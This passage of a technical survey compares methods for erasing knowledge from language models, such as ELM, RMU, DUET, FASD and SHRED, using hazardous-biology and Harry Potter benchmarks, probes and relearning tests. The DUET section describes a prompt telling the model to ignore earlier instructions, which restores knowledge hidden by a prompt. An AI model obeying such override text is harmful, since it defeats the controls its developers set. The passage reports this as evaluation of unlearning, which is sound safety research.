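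Zhang stopped the leak by giving the model only the information that the character could perceive. Eldan and Russinovich do something similar when they use a dictionary to replace "Hogwarts" with "Mystic Academy" before the original model reads the passage. The model then has less information to ignore, whereas ELM leaves the document intact and relies on the prefix.

These findings weaken the claim that the novice stands in for an untaught model, but they matter less for ELM than for a method that copied the novice directly. ELM uses the ratio between the novice and expert probabilities, so the novice only needs to be less knowledgeable than the expert. A novice that gives "Ron" a 60% probability is a poor model of ignorance, yet the target at η = 2 still lowers "Ron" to 10%. The method fails when both prefixes give the same probabilities, because every ratio is then 1 and the target equals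 the original prediction at any η. The facts most likely to survive are therefore those that the surrounding text makes obvious and those the model uses even under the novice prefix.

Extrapolating past the novice also does not lead to the untaught model. Such a model would choose between "Tom" and "his" according to ordinary English, while ELM's target favours whichever word is more typical of a novice, who has at least heard of the subject. A model never trained on text about Harry Potter would treat "Hogwarts" as an unfamiliar name and carry on, but ELM's student has to recognise that a passage belongs to the erased subject before it can respond as trained. For smaller models, Gandikota and colleagues make that recognition explicit by training the student to acknowledge the concept as harmful and suggest another topic.

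## Erasure of Language Memory: what training required and what it achieved

Erased Stable Diffusion needs only the name of the target concept. To erase a concept from a language model, Gandikota and colleagues' ELM requires a target distribution, thousands of passages about the concept, and a second collection of text on which the model's behavior should stay the same. Smaller models also need training in what to write once the concept has come up.

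### Passages in place of a name

The forget sets for hazardous knowledge came from collections that Li and colleagues had assembled alongside the WMDP test. The biology collection consists of research papers, and the cybersecurity collection comes from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Gandikota and colleagues used 5,000 biology passages and 1,000 cybersecurity passages, each at most 700 characters long. To erase Harry Potter, they used 3,000 passages from the novels with the same length limit, for a total of at most 2.1 million characters. Eldan and Russinovich had used several times as much of the novels' text, 2.1 million tokens.

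Li and colleagues' experts wrote the WMDP questions from the biology papers. A model trained to forget those papers may therefore do worse on WMDP than on new questions about the same subject. This doesn't favour ELM over its competitors on WMDP, because the competitors trained on the same collections.

The retain set can be general text, such as Wikipedia articles, or harmless material close to the target. Li and colleagues released a collection of biology papers to serve as the second kind.

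### Three losses

ELM trains the student on a weighted sum of three losses:

L = λ₁L_erase + λ₂L_retain + λ₃L_fluency

The erasing loss is the cross-entropy between the student's predictions on the forget passages and the target built from the expert and novice prefixes. The retain loss is the cross-entropy between the student's and the original model's predictions on the retain set. Because the student starts as a copy of the original, the retain loss begins at its minimum and has an effect only once erasure starts to change the student's predictions on the retain set.

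The fluency loss addresses a mismatch between how the student trains and how it generates text. During training on the forget passages, the student predicts each word from text written by a person. When it generates text, it continues from its own words. If one of them is odd, the next prediction starts from a context unlike anything in the forget set, and the errors can build up. Erased Stable Diffusion largely avoids this mismatch because its student trains on its own partly generated images.

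To make training text for the fluency loss, the program adds the stock reply that describes the concept as harmful and proposes another topic to the end of a forget passage. The original model then continues the text, sampling each token from the erasing target instead of its usual predictions. The program steers the text away from the forget passage but treats the newly generated tokens as ordinary context. The student takes the whole sequence as input but learns to match the target only on the generated tokens, so it is never trained to write the hazardous passage. Developers can change the stock reply to produce a different behaviour.

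### Small adapters in early layers

Gandikota and colleagues trained only rank-4 adapters on layers 4 to 7 of Zephyr-7B. Adapters on early layers erased more than those on later layers. Higher ranks brought no clear benefit.

Training the full weights of these layers instead of adapters reduced biology accuracy further, to 25.4% compared with 29.7%. But it also reduced MMLU from 58.5% to 45.2%, compared with 56.6% for the adapters. The model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation marked out of 10, fell from 7.3 to 3.4, compared with 7.1 for the adapters. Restricting how far the weights can move therefore protects general ability better than the retain loss alone.

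Accuracy on the erased subjects dropped suddenly about halfway through training and then declined slowly. Biology took longer to erase than cybersecurity, perhaps because the model started with more knowledge of it.

### Results on hazardous knowledge

Gandikota and colleagues judge erasure by three criteria. "Innocence" means that no trace of the knowledge remains, "specificity" that other abilities survive, and "seamlessness" that the model still writes fluently when the erased subject comes up. To measure seamlessness, they had each erased model continue prompts from the forget set and used a second language model, q, to score the resulting tokens x₁, …, xₙ. The score, called reverse perplexity, is

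exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ log q(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

A value of 10 means that, on average, the second model was as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Lower values are supposed to indicate more fluent text.

ELM's main competitor is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues published with the WMDP test. It trains a few early layers to move a model's activations for hazardous text towards a large random vector, while a second loss keeps its activations for other text close to their original values. An earlier version steered activations along the difference between two prompts, one beginning "You are a novice at" and the other "You are an expert at". The contrast between novice and expert therefore predates ELM, and Samuel Marks co-wrote both the RMU and ELM papers.

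| Model | Version | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU | Reverse perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | Original | 64.4% | 44.3% | 58.5% | 6.0 |
| | RMU | 30.5% | 27.3% | 57.5% | 24.8 |
| | ELM | 29.7% | 27.2% | 56.6% | 10.9 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | Original | 71.3% | 46.7% | 63.7% | 3.6 |
| | RMU | 46.2% | 31.9% | 56.5% | 3.0 |
| | ELM | 32.2% | 27.2% | 61.6% | 7.4 |
| Llama3-70B | Original | 82.4% | 54.8% | 77.7% | 2.8 |
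| | ELM | 33.7% | 28.2% | 75.2% | 4.8 |
| | ELM without fluency loss | 32.1% | 28.0% | 75.7% | 4.3 |

On Zephyr-7B, ELM and RMU erased about equally well and RMU preserved slightly more general knowledge, but they differed much more in reverse perplexity. ELM's lead in erasure on Llama3-8B-Instruct is harder to interpret. Gandikota and colleagues tested the Zephyr model that Li and colleagues had released, but tuned RMU themselves for the other models, using a limited search. Their RMU version of Mistral-7B scored 27.1% on MMLU, barely above chance, so poor RMU settings may explain part of ELM's lead.

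The original Llama3-70B scored 57 percentage points above chance in biology, and ELM without the fluency loss removed 50 of them. Adding the fluency loss made every measure in the table slightly worse for this model. In Qwen2.5-32B, ELM without the fluency loss lowered the biology score from 82.7% to 32.7% and the MMLU score from 80.8% to 78.8%. The method therefore needs the scripted change of topic only as a repair for small models.

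### What each loss contributes

Gandikota and colleagues removed or randomised parts of the training on Zephyr-7B, one at a time and then two together.

| Training | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU | Reverse perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ELM | 29.7% | 27.2% | 56.6% | 11 |
| No erasing loss | 64.8% | 42.7% | 58.0% | 3 |
| No retain loss | 24.3% | 25.8% | 23.6% | 22 |
| No fluency loss | 27.6% | 26.4% | 55.7% | 30 |
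| Random erasing target | 57.9% | 28.7% | 57.8% | 11 |
| Random text in fluency loss | 29.8% | 30.0% | 56.6% | 13 |
| Both random | 51.3% | 30.6% | 58.4% | 10 |

Without the retain loss, MMLU fell to 23.6%, slightly below chance, and the MT-Bench score fell to 1.2. This model's low biology score is not evidence of erasure, because the model could no longer answer questions on any subject.

Erased Stable Diffusion has no retain loss, yet erasing one object lowered recognition of the others by only 15 points on average. The difference probably arises because its student trains with a single name as the prompt, whereas ELM's student trains on continuous prose. Most words in a biology paper are ordinary English, and the target changes the predictions for those words too. Eldan and Russinovich raised the same objection to penalising a model for every word of a novel. The layers being trained also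 process all other text, so damage to them affects every subject.

With the fluency and retain losses but no erasing loss, accuracy on the biology questions stayed at 64.8%. So a model can learn to change the topic when it writes and still pick the right answer to a multiple-choice question. Lynch and colleagues had found the same gap in the Harry Potter model using two-choice questions.

The losses also trade off against each other. In Llama3-8B, removing the fluency loss lowered biology accuracy from 37% to 28% but raised reverse perplexity from 8 to 22. Raising the weight of the fluency loss above its default did not make the text more fluent by this measure.

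The last row of the ablation table shows that low reverse perplexity does not guarantee readable text. With both parts randomised, the model scored slightly better than full ELM, but its sample output repeats the word "crefactor" over and over with rising numbers. Repetition scores well because a second model can easily predict it. The random erasing target matched ELM's score of 11, and its sample was also incoherent. A high value, such as RMU's 24.8, does still indicate a problem.

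The results for Llama3-8B-Instruct also complicate the claim that ELM is the more fluent method, because ELM's reverse perplexity was 7.4 and RMU's was 3.0 (lower is more fluent). However, RMU erased much less of that model's biology knowledge, so it also disturbed the model's writing less.

### Harry Potter and neighbouring subjects

Gandikota and colleagues repeated the Harry Potter experiment on Llama-2-7B Chat, the model Eldan and Russinovich had used. They expanded Lynch and colleagues' trivia questions from two choices to four. The original model answered 66.4% correctly, the released "Who's Harry Potter" model 58.6%, and the ELM model 38.3%. MMLU scores fell from 47.0% to 43.1% with "Who's Harry Potter" and to 45.3% with ELM. The two erased models were equally fluent as measured by reverse perplexity.

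ELM was clearly the better method by this test, though it erased Harry Potter less completely than it erased biology. It removed about 68% of the original model's accuracy above chance, compared with 88% for biology in Zephyr-7B. RMU reached 51.0%, but Gandikota and colleagues caution that a broader search for settings might improve that result.

An average MMLU score can hide losses in individual subjects. Li and colleagues found that RMU preserved accuracy in college-level biology and computer science but greatly reduced it in virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the target. Gandikota and colleagues report that both RMU and ELM lowered accuracy on related subjects, though ELM lowered it less. They describe the reductions as slight and list damage to neighbouring concepts among ELM's limitations.

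An outside comparison was less favourable. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) tested both methods on eleven concepts, including baseball, uranium and Harry Potter. The models answered open questions about each concept and about similar subjects, such as *The Lord of the Rings* for Harry Potter. The table gives each score as a share of the original model's score.

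| Model | Method | Target concept | Similar subjects | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | ELM | 15.0% | 53.9% | 89.3% |
| | RMU | 21.8% | 77.2% | 92.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ELM | 21.2% | 71.1% | 98.2% |
| | RMU | 8.3% | 86.7% | 99.3% |

In both models, ELM reduced accuracy on similar subjects more than RMU did. It cut that accuracy by almost half on Gemma, and on Llama it also erased less than RMU. The study introduces a competing method, but its comparison of ELM with RMU seems fair because it searched 100 settings for each method and concept. However, its forget set for each concept was a single Wikipedia article, whereas Gandikota and colleagues had used thousands of passages. With so little text, ELM's student may not learn to distinguish the concept from similar subjects. So ELM's precision on hazardous biology does not necessarily carry over to other subjects and smaller forget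 sets.

### What the activations can show

Gandikota and colleagues looked for leftover knowledge inside the model with linear probes, following Li and colleagues' procedure. Given the activation vector h for a question, a probe assigns the four answers the probabilities

softmax(Wh + b)

Training adjusts the probe's parameters, W and b, and leaves the language model unchanged. The probe is trained on half of the WMDP questions and tested on the other half. Using a separate probe for each layer shows whether the answer can be read from any of them.

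The probes scored close to chance at every layer for both ELM and RMU. They scored higher for a third method, Representation Noising, which left some cybersecurity knowledge readable.

Gandikota and colleagues also measured the length, or norm, of the activation vectors for text from the forget set. Both ELM and RMU produced unusual norms in the early layers. ELM's norms returned to normal in the middle layers, while RMU's remained abnormal through the last layer. The researchers suggest that this lasting disturbance makes RMU's output less fluent. They think ELM changes how the model first processes and retrieves knowledge, after which the later layers predict text much as before.

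A probe's accuracy counts as evidence only alongside a control, because high accuracy may reflect what the probe has memorised rather than what the model represents (Belinkov 2021, *Probing Classifiers*). Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, therefore compare each probe with one trained on labels that it can only memorise. Linear probes did well on this comparison, which supports using a linear probe for ELM.

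The ELM result is a failure to find knowledge, which is harder to interpret than a success. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes a negative result as weak evidence of absence, since it shows only that a linear probe cannot read the property at the chosen point. Hewitt and Liang found that some information about grammar was available only to more complex probes. Probes also read activations, not the weights that produce them. If ELM's changes in layers 4 to 7 stop a question from calling up a fact, the fact will be missing from the activations even if later layers still store it.

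Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, tested probes on models whose knowledge was known in advance. He taught small models the birth cities of invented people, then trained them to forget some of those cities. In one version he froze the lower layers during forgetting, so the facts certainly survived there. Another version had never learned the facts. He could not distinguish the two versions by questioning them, but he could with linear probes, so a probe can detect knowledge that no longer appears in a model's answers.

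The same probes failed to detect knowledge that RMU had left behind. In a model with 0.6 billion parameters, they scored 10% after RMU, the same as on the never-taught model. Yet with further training, the RMU model regained the facts far faster than the never-taught model could learn them. Kaleem did not test ELM, and his facts were single words in small models. Still, chance-level probe scores cannot establish that ELM removed knowledge, and recovery tests on ELM itself give more direct evidence.

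### Comparison with a model that never learned the subject

The sample outputs from the erased Zephyr-7B do not look much like those of a model that never encountered the concept. When asked how differences between two virus families affect vaccine development, the model suggested that "alphaviruses are alpha dominant", then called the subject too dangerous to pursue. It answered a question about an infection that causes abscesses with a monologue on herpes and twelve-step recovery groups. When asked about reverse genetics, it produced a page of inspirational quotations with doubtful attributions.

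Most of these sentences are grammatical, and they reveal nothing hazardous. But a model with no knowledge of viruses would probably offer a plausible guess in the style of the question, since it would have no reason to find the subject dangerous. The script instead trains the student to treat the subject as dangerous by presenting the topic as forbidden. Gandikota and colleagues acknowledge that the text is sometimes meaningless and suggest that the target may change the probabilities too much.

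The samples on harmless topics stayed much closer to the original model's. Advice on teaching a biology class was almost the same, and a chocolate cake recipe included an extra cup of chocolate chips. In an answer about the moons of Mars, the erased model gave two incompatible distances for Phobos where the original gave one, but a single answer can't show whether erasure caused the error.

A stricter test compares the probabilities that the models assign to the correct answer. Nothing in the training of Kaleem's never-taught model would lead it to rank a person's true birth city below other cities. Every model that had gone through forgetting gave the true city a much lower probability than the never-taught model did. After RMU, the average log probability was 7.8 lower, a factor of about 2,400 in probability. Other methods lowered it much further.

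ELM's target can cause the same error, because it can push the probability of a name such as "Ron" far below even the simulated novice's estimate. A model that had never been trained on the books would still give "Ron" some probability as a common first name. The WMDP scores could not reveal this problem, because they compare the probabilities of the letters A to D, not those of the answers' wording.

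Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, studied this distance from an untaught model more broadly. For each model they taught invented facts, they also trained a matching model without the facts to be forgotten. Methods that only made those facts less likely left models about twice as far from the matching model as methods that restored the predictions from before the facts were learned. ELM belongs partly to each group, since it trains towards a specified distribution but pushes that distribution well past the novice. Yang and Yeung also found that models close to the matching model on the wording used in training often still showed knowledge of the facts when a prompt phrased them differently.

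Gandikota and colleagues did not compare ELM's results with a model never trained on the hazardous material, which would have required training a large model from scratch on filtered data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) has since supplied suitable models. Its baseline has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens of unfiltered text, and its other versions were trained on data without the hazardous biology. Applying ELM to the baseline would show whether the resulting model assigns probabilities similar to those of the filtered models and writes about viruses in a similar way.

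## Later language-model methods that learn from an ignorant copy of the model

ELM computes its training target from two prompted versions of the original model, an expert and a novice. Several methods from 2026 keep the frozen original as the teacher but make it ignorant in other ways. Some instruct it to withhold the knowledge. Others flatten its attention, lower the scores of particular tokens, or correct its predictions with two smaller models.

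### An instruction that only the teacher sees

A developer can suppress a subject without training by adding an instruction to the prompt. In *DUET*, Zhong, Yang and Zhu (2026) told Llama-3.2-3B to answer "as if you never knew about" the Harry Potter books. On 500 questions about the books, its score for overlap with the correct answers fell from 40.0 to 4.5 out of 100. But a second prompt telling the model to ignore earlier instructions brought the score back to 37.6. DUET trains the effect of the instruction into the weights, so there is no instruction to override. The same attack raised the trained model's score only from 6.0 to 7.3.

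Each training example is a question x. The frozen teacher receives an instruction i followed by x, while the student receives x alone. Both compute logits for the first token of the response. Let K be the 1,000 tokens with the highest teacher logits. Training reduces

Σ H(zₛ(k|x) − z(k|i, x)), summed over the tokens k in K

where z and zₛ are the teacher's and student's logits. H is the Huber loss, which grows with the square of a small difference but only in proportion to a large one. Matching 5,000 tokens weakened the forgetting, probably because the extra tokens carry little information, and matching only one damaged other knowledge.

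As in concept ablation, the target is the original model's response to a different prompt. The method has no erasure strength, so its target, unlike ELM's, can't go beyond the instructed teacher's own prediction.

The same loss also protects other knowledge. The program mixes in general questions, and the teacher receives the instruction with those too. An instruction about Harry Potter should not change the answer to a question about geography, so the student learns to keep its original answer. This works only if the instruction is specific. When Zhong and colleagues used "Do not answer any question", the score on retained questions fell from 84.3 to 50.5. With the specific instruction, the score was 78.3.

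DUET needs very little data. For Harry Potter, Zhong and colleagues used 100 questions about the books, with no answers, and 100 general questions. Together these came to 2,233 tokens, while the novels contain about 1.44 million. For hazardous knowledge they used 200 questions per subject and tested Zephyr-7B on samples of the WMDP questions:

| Method | Biology | MMLU after erasing biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU after erasing cybersecurity |
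|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.7% | 58.1% | 43.7% | 58.1% |
| Training on written refusals | 64.8% | 60.4% | 40.9% | 60.6% |
| RMU | 31.9% | 57.2% | 26.9% | 57.8% |
| DUET | 29.4% | 60.6% | 26.6% | 60.7% |

ELM's scores for the same model are very close to DUET's. Training on written refusals barely changed accuracy, so matching a thousand logits does more than teach the wording of a refusal. But in these WMDP tests, DUET's teacher was following instructions to refuse, rather than imitating ignorance. For cybersecurity, it had to refuse with one fixed sentence. The low scores are therefore better evidence that the student withholds answers than that it has lost the knowledge.

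DUET trains only the first token, so it relies on the rest of the response following from a good start. This worked less well when the model had to continue a passage. The score on Harry Potter passages fell from 26.5 to 7.1, but the score on general passages also fell, from 65.8 to 55.3. Training on statements instead of questions, with an instruction about continuing text, gave scores of 1.6 on Harry Potter passages and 67.2 on general ones. In both versions, the loss does not cover what the student should write once the response contains part of the answer.

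### Training on the student's own responses

On-policy self-distillation covers the whole response. The student first writes a response y to the question. The frozen teacher then reads the instruction, the question and the student's response, and predicts each token from the ones before it. Training reduces the average over all T positions of

D( P(· | i, x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ Pₛ(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) )

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The student therefore gets a correction at every token, in the situations that its own writing produces. ELM's fluency loss has a similar purpose, but there the original model writes the continuation.

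Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CUSE*, applied this to models that read both images and text. Their main benchmark, MLLMU-Bench, contains invented people with photographs and biographies, and the model has to forget some of them. A response about such a person mixes the forgotten name with harmless details, such as the colour of a coat. CUSE therefore gives more weight to the tokens that depend on the person's identity. It replaces the face in the photograph and any identifying words in the question, then measures how much the original model's probability for each token of the response falls:

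Δₜ = log P(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) − log P(yₜ | x′, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

Here x′ is the altered input. The weight rises from 1 for tokens with no fall to 3 for tokens with the largest fall, before a final rescaling.

An experiment on LLaVA-1.5-7B measured the contribution of each idea separately. The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the people to be forgotten and about the other people.

| Version | Forgotten people | Other people |
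|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.2% | 60.7% |
| Fixed responses instead of the student's own | 57.0% | 60.3% |
| Student's responses, equal weights | 24.0% | 59.7% |
| Student's responses, random weights | 28.0% | 58.7% |
| Full method | 11.2% | 60.5% |

Training on the student's own responses made by far the larger difference. The final 11.2% is well below chance. A model that guessed without knowing the answers would score near chance, so this one may instead be refusing to choose or avoiding the right option.

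### A teacher that completes the answer

*Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* identifies a flaw in this kind of teacher. Its method, Forget-Aware Self-Distillation (FASD), also uses on-policy training, with a teacher instructed that it has no information about the person in the photograph.

Suppose the person is called Jasper Norwood. Early in training, the student still generates "The person's name is Jasper". The teacher receives this text along with its instruction and predicts the next token. Even if the instruction made "Jasper" unlikely, the name is now in the text. The teacher's weights still link it to "Norwood", which is also the natural way to finish the sentence. The teacher therefore gives "Norwood" a high probability, and the student, which is trained to match the teacher, is rewarded for completing the name it should forget.

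FASD removes the name from the teacher's prediction before the student sees it. If B is the set of blocked tokens, the target is

P̃(t) = P(t) / Σ P(u), summed over the tokens u outside B

for every token t outside B, and zero for the rest. For example, if the teacher gives "Norwood" 90%, "Smith" 6% and a full stop 4%, the target is 60% for "Smith" and 40% for the full stop. The set B always contains the first token of each version of the name. It contains a later token only when the response already ends with the part of the name that comes before it. Without that condition, the mask would also suppress ordinary words that happen to share a token with the name.

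A second loss uses the benchmark's reference answers to lower the probability of the name directly, and a third preserves answers about other people. The table below shows results for Qwen3-VL-8B with parts of the method removed. For the last column, the prompt required the model to choose an option, so refusing could not lower the score.

| Version | Accuracy on forgotten people | Accuracy when forced to choose |
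|---|---|---|
| Original model | 61.7% | 64.2% |
| Full method | 5.0% | 15.8% |
| No mask | 16.7% | 21.7% |
| No direct lowering of the name | 42.5% | 50.0% |
| No instructed teacher | 53.3% | 58.3% |

Leaving out the mask more than tripled the ordinary accuracy, although the other two parts mattered more. The comparison doesn't isolate name completion, because the mask also blocks the first token of the name everywhere. The paper's attacks on the finished model don't isolate it either. For example, the "answer prefill" attack starts the response with "The correct answer is:" but supplies no part of a name. The forgetting was also narrower than these figures suggest, since accuracy on reworded questions with altered photographs fell only from 60.8% to 40.0%.

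CUSE has no mask, but the student still forgot. One likely reason is that on-policy training itself limits the damage. As the student learns not to write "Jasper", half-finished names become rare in its responses, so the teacher has fewer chances to complete one.

*LEAF-OPD* (Pang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) measured the same weakness in text-only models. It compared the teacher's log probability for each token of factual responses written by the original model, with and without an instruction to refuse. In one example, the response gave a man's birthplace as Kuwait City. The instruction made the first token much less likely, but its effect faded quickly as the context included more of the factual sentence. The same teacher refused when asked the question directly, so checking its written answers would not have revealed the problem.

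To fix this, they briefly fine-tune the teacher to refuse more firmly under the instruction if the instruction lowers the log probability of factual tokens by an average of less than 1, over either the whole response or its second half. An average drop of 1 divides a typical token's probability by about 2.7. The fine-tuned model then serves as both the frozen teacher and the student's starting point. This fine-tuning needs no list of forbidden names, so it is easier to apply to a whole field of knowledge. On RWKU, a benchmark about real people, the resulting method scored 34% higher for forgetting than the next best method.

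### The same test for ELM's target

ELM meets the condition for this flaw more often than the on-policy methods do because it trains on passages written by people. Whenever a name or technical term in those passages spans several tokens, its correct beginning is already in the context when the student predicts the rest, however much the student has forgotten.

What follows is different, though, because ELM's target depends on the ratio between the novice's and the expert's predictions. Suppose a passage has reached "Jasper" and both prefixes leave "Norwood" almost certain:

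| Next token | No prefix | Expert | Novice | ELM's target, η = 1 | η = 2 | η = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Norwood" | 99% | 99.5% | 98% | 96% | 86% | 8% |
| Any other | 1% | 0.5% | 2% | 4% | 14% | 92% |

A student copying the novice would learn to complete the name 98% of the time. The ratio in ELM's target has an advantage over a single instructed teacher because it can lower the name's probability even though both versions of the teacher would complete it, provided that the expert gives the name a slightly higher probability than the novice does and η is large enough.

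This is difficult once a term has begun, because the two predictions then have little room to differ. If the novice gave "Norwood" 99.1% and the expert 99.0%, the target would give the name a higher probability than the original model does. Read literally, η = 500 would make the name practically certain in this case and practically impossible in the table's example.

Pang and colleagues' measurements indirectly support the idea that the gap shrinks as the correct text accumulates. The support is indirect because an instruction to refuse naturally has less effect once an answer is under way, and ELM's novice is not refusing. ELM's low WMDP scores show that the problem does not prevent erasure in general, but it might not show up in those scores because choosing a letter from A to D never requires the model to finish a partly written term. Computing ELM's target at the first and later tokens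 of terms in the biology papers would test this directly. A mask like FASD's would be harder to add because it needs a list of answers to block, which a collection of research papers does not provide.

### Teachers weakened without a prompt

*Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* changes how the teacher reads the text. The method divides the attention scores by a temperature τ greater than 1, which spreads each token's attention more evenly over the earlier ones:

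softmax(QKᵀ / (τ√d)) V

If two earlier tokens have scores of 4 and 0, their attention weights are 98% and 2% at τ = 1, but 73% and 27% at τ = 4. A higher τ spreads the teacher's attention more evenly across the context. The student uses ordinary attention and learns to match the teacher's predictions on the forget set.

This works because recalling facts depends on precise attention more than producing grammar does. Raising the temperature made names and other factual words in TOFU's answers much harder for the teacher to predict, but affected words such as "is" and "the" less. Too high a temperature makes the teacher incoherent, so the developer must choose a value for each task. When Llama-2-7B was trained to forget a tenth of TOFU's invented authors, its forgetting score rose from 3 to 79 out of 100, while its score for general ability fell only from 76 to 74. Negative preference optimisation,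 a widely used alternative that penalises the original answers, scored 73 for forgetting but reduced general ability to 57.

Smoothing should also weaken name completion somewhat, since linking "Norwood" to an earlier "Jasper" requires attention. But smoothing may not prevent the completion, because the most recent token also reaches the later layers without passing through attention.

Another approach is to edit the teacher's output. *UNDIAL* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2024), released eight months before ELM, is the earliest example here. At each position in a forget passage, it subtracts a constant γ from the logit of the token that actually comes next, and the student learns to match the resulting probabilities. If the original model gives that token 90%, γ = 3 lowers its target probability to 31%, and γ = 10 lowers it to 0.04%. All other tokens keep their relative probabilities, so the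 target distribution has none of the shifts in probability between harmless words that ELM's formula produces.

The target also stops changing once the token's probability is close to zero. In the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo, a measure of how much memorised text an attacker could extract fell from 0.202 to 0.019 at γ = 10. Tripling γ lowered it only to 0.013 and left general ability almost unchanged. But the quality of the model's free writing had already fallen by γ = 10, from 0.72 to 0.45 on a scale where 1 is best. Dong and colleagues also tested a version that spares ordinary English by changing only names and nouns.

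*SHRED* (Hu, Rostami and colleagues, 2026) chooses the tokens by probability instead. Even in a memorised passage, names, dates and unusual events tend to be less predictable than the words around them. SHRED ranks the tokens in each passage by the original model's probability and, by default, selects the less probable half. At those positions, it removes the correct token from the target. At the other positions, the target is the original model's prediction, so the ordinary words in the forget set serve as a retain set. Selecting every token, which is close to UNDIAL, gave a worse balance between forgetting and general ability.

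Hu and colleagues tested SHRED on a model deliberately trained on a set of facts. The model's overlap with the memorised text fell from 1.00 to 0.11, compared with 0.12 for a model that had never seen the facts, and its MMLU score did not fall. SHRED did worse on news articles, where the model's knowledge of articles it was meant to retain dropped from 0.55 to 0.39. SHRED preserved general ability better when training all the weights than when training low-rank adapters, the opposite of what Gandikota and colleagues found for ELM.

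The selection rule may bring back the completion problem. A model that has memorised the name "Jasper Norwood" can easily predict "Norwood" after "Jasper", so the token would probably fall in the half that SHRED leaves alone, and training would preserve the link between the two words. UNDIAL avoids this because it lowers the probability of every correct token. Hu and colleagues acknowledge a different limitation for hazardous knowledge, which is that SHRED can remove only what the forget passages contain. The WMDP questions cover concepts that are missing from the released collections.

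Merchant and Levy (2026), in *Divergence Decoding*, use models that are actually ignorant of the material. They fine-tune two small models, p on data that includes the forget set and q on the retain set alone, and use them to correct the large model P:

Q̂(t|h) ∝ P(t|h) · [q(t|h) / p(t|h)]^α

This is ELM's formula with two trained models in place of the novice and expert prefixes. It should also work better when a name is half written. A model that was not trained on "Jasper Norwood" is unlikely to continue "Jasper" with "Norwood", so the ratio still lowers the probability of "Norwood" after "Jasper".

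On TOFU, Merchant and Levy used two 1-billion-parameter models to correct an 8-billion-parameter model. At α = 1.5, the corrected model scored 0.78 on a combined measure of forgetting, privacy and general ability, the same as a model retrained without the forgotten authors. A single student model trained to reproduce the correction scored 0.73, while the best earlier methods that change the weights scored 0.67 and UNDIAL scored 0.60. The privacy part of the score measures whether the model treats the forgotten text like text it has never seen. Raising α to 2 lowered the privacy score from 0.95 to 0.73 because the correction overshot the retrained model. ELM's η = 500 is far larger than these values of α, but the two are not directly comparable because trained models usually differ from each other much more than prompted ones do.

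The method mainly needs a suitable small model. TOFU uses invented authors, so a model that wasn't trained on them has no information about them. But a small model trained on the web may already have learned something about viruses or Harry Potter. The choice of model family also matters. Merchant and Levy say that small models from other families remain competitive, but the best of these scored only 0.59 on TOFU.

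They also tested the method on a generator that produces images token by token. They fine-tuned p on half of the dog classes in ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and q on the other half. Setting α = 1 reduced recognition of the forgotten classes from 97% to 20%. At α = 5 it fell to 1%, while recognition of the retained classes stayed at 96%. Image quality fell for the forgotten classes, where an AI judge preferred the corrected image to the original model's 38% of the time at α = 1 and 31% at α = 5. In these tests, they applied the correction during generation and did not train it into the weights.

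### Separate origins and different requirements

Unlike the ELM paper, the papers on DUET, FASD, CUSE, SHRED and Divergence Decoding cite neither Erased Stable Diffusion nor concept ablation. Ding and colleagues do cite SalUn, which also works on image generators, but it works by selecting which weights to change. DUET grew out of research on suppressing knowledge with prompts, and FASD and CUSE adapted a technique for teaching models to reason. Merchant and Levy derived their formula from older statistical methods for combining probability models. They arrived independently at the same ratio as ELM, which suggests that the ratio is a natural way to describe what a less informed model would predict.

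The table compares what the methods require, with ELM included for reference. For Divergence Decoding, it describes the version that trains a student.

| Method | Source of the teacher's ignorance | Data needed | What the student sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELM | Contrast between novice and expert prefixes | Forget and retain passages | The passage, without a prefix |
| UNDIAL | Lower logit for each correct token | Forget passages | The passage |
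| DUET | Instruction | Questions about the target, general questions | The question, without the instruction |
| CUSE | Instruction | Forget and retain questions with images, altered copies of the forget inputs | The image, the question and its own response |
| FASD | Instruction and a mask over the answer | Forget and retain questions with images and answers, a list of names to block | The image and question, with its own response or the reference answer |
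| LEAF-OPD | Instruction, with extra training for a weak teacher | Forget and retain questions, examples for training the teacher | The question and its own response |
| Attention smoothing | Flattened attention | Forget and retain text | The same text, with normal attention |
| SHRED | Correct token removed where it was hardest to predict | Forget text only | The same text |
| Divergence Decoding | Difference between two small models | Forget and retain text for the small models, forget text for the student | The forget text |

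## Where the concept enters the network: prompts in image models, stored knowledge in language models

Erased Stable Diffusion needs only a concept's name to erase it, while the language-model methods need more, largely because the networks are built differently. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the whole prompt enters the image network through one set of matrices, so changing how those matrices process a name changes the images the model generates from it. A language model has no separate set of matrices for the prompt, because the prompt, the stored knowledge and the answer all pass through the same layers.

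### Redirecting a name with one equation

In each cross-attention layer, two matrices turn a text vector c into its key, W_k c, and its value, W_v c. The U-Net receives the prompt only through these keys and values.

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, use this to redirect concepts without any training. Let c be the text vector for an artist's name and c* the vector for "art". If a new matrix W satisfies Wc = W₀c*, where W₀ is the original matrix, the layer responds to the artist's name as it used to respond to "art". For a set E of concepts to redirect and a set P to preserve, the method minimises

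Σ ‖Wcᵢ − W₀cᵢ*‖² (over i in E) + Σ ‖Wcⱼ − W₀cⱼ‖² (over j in P)

This is a least-squares problem, so setting the derivative with respect to W to zero gives the answer directly:

W = (Σ W₀cᵢ*cᵢᵀ + Σ W₀cⱼcⱼᵀ)(Σ cᵢcᵢᵀ + Σ cⱼcⱼᵀ)⁻¹

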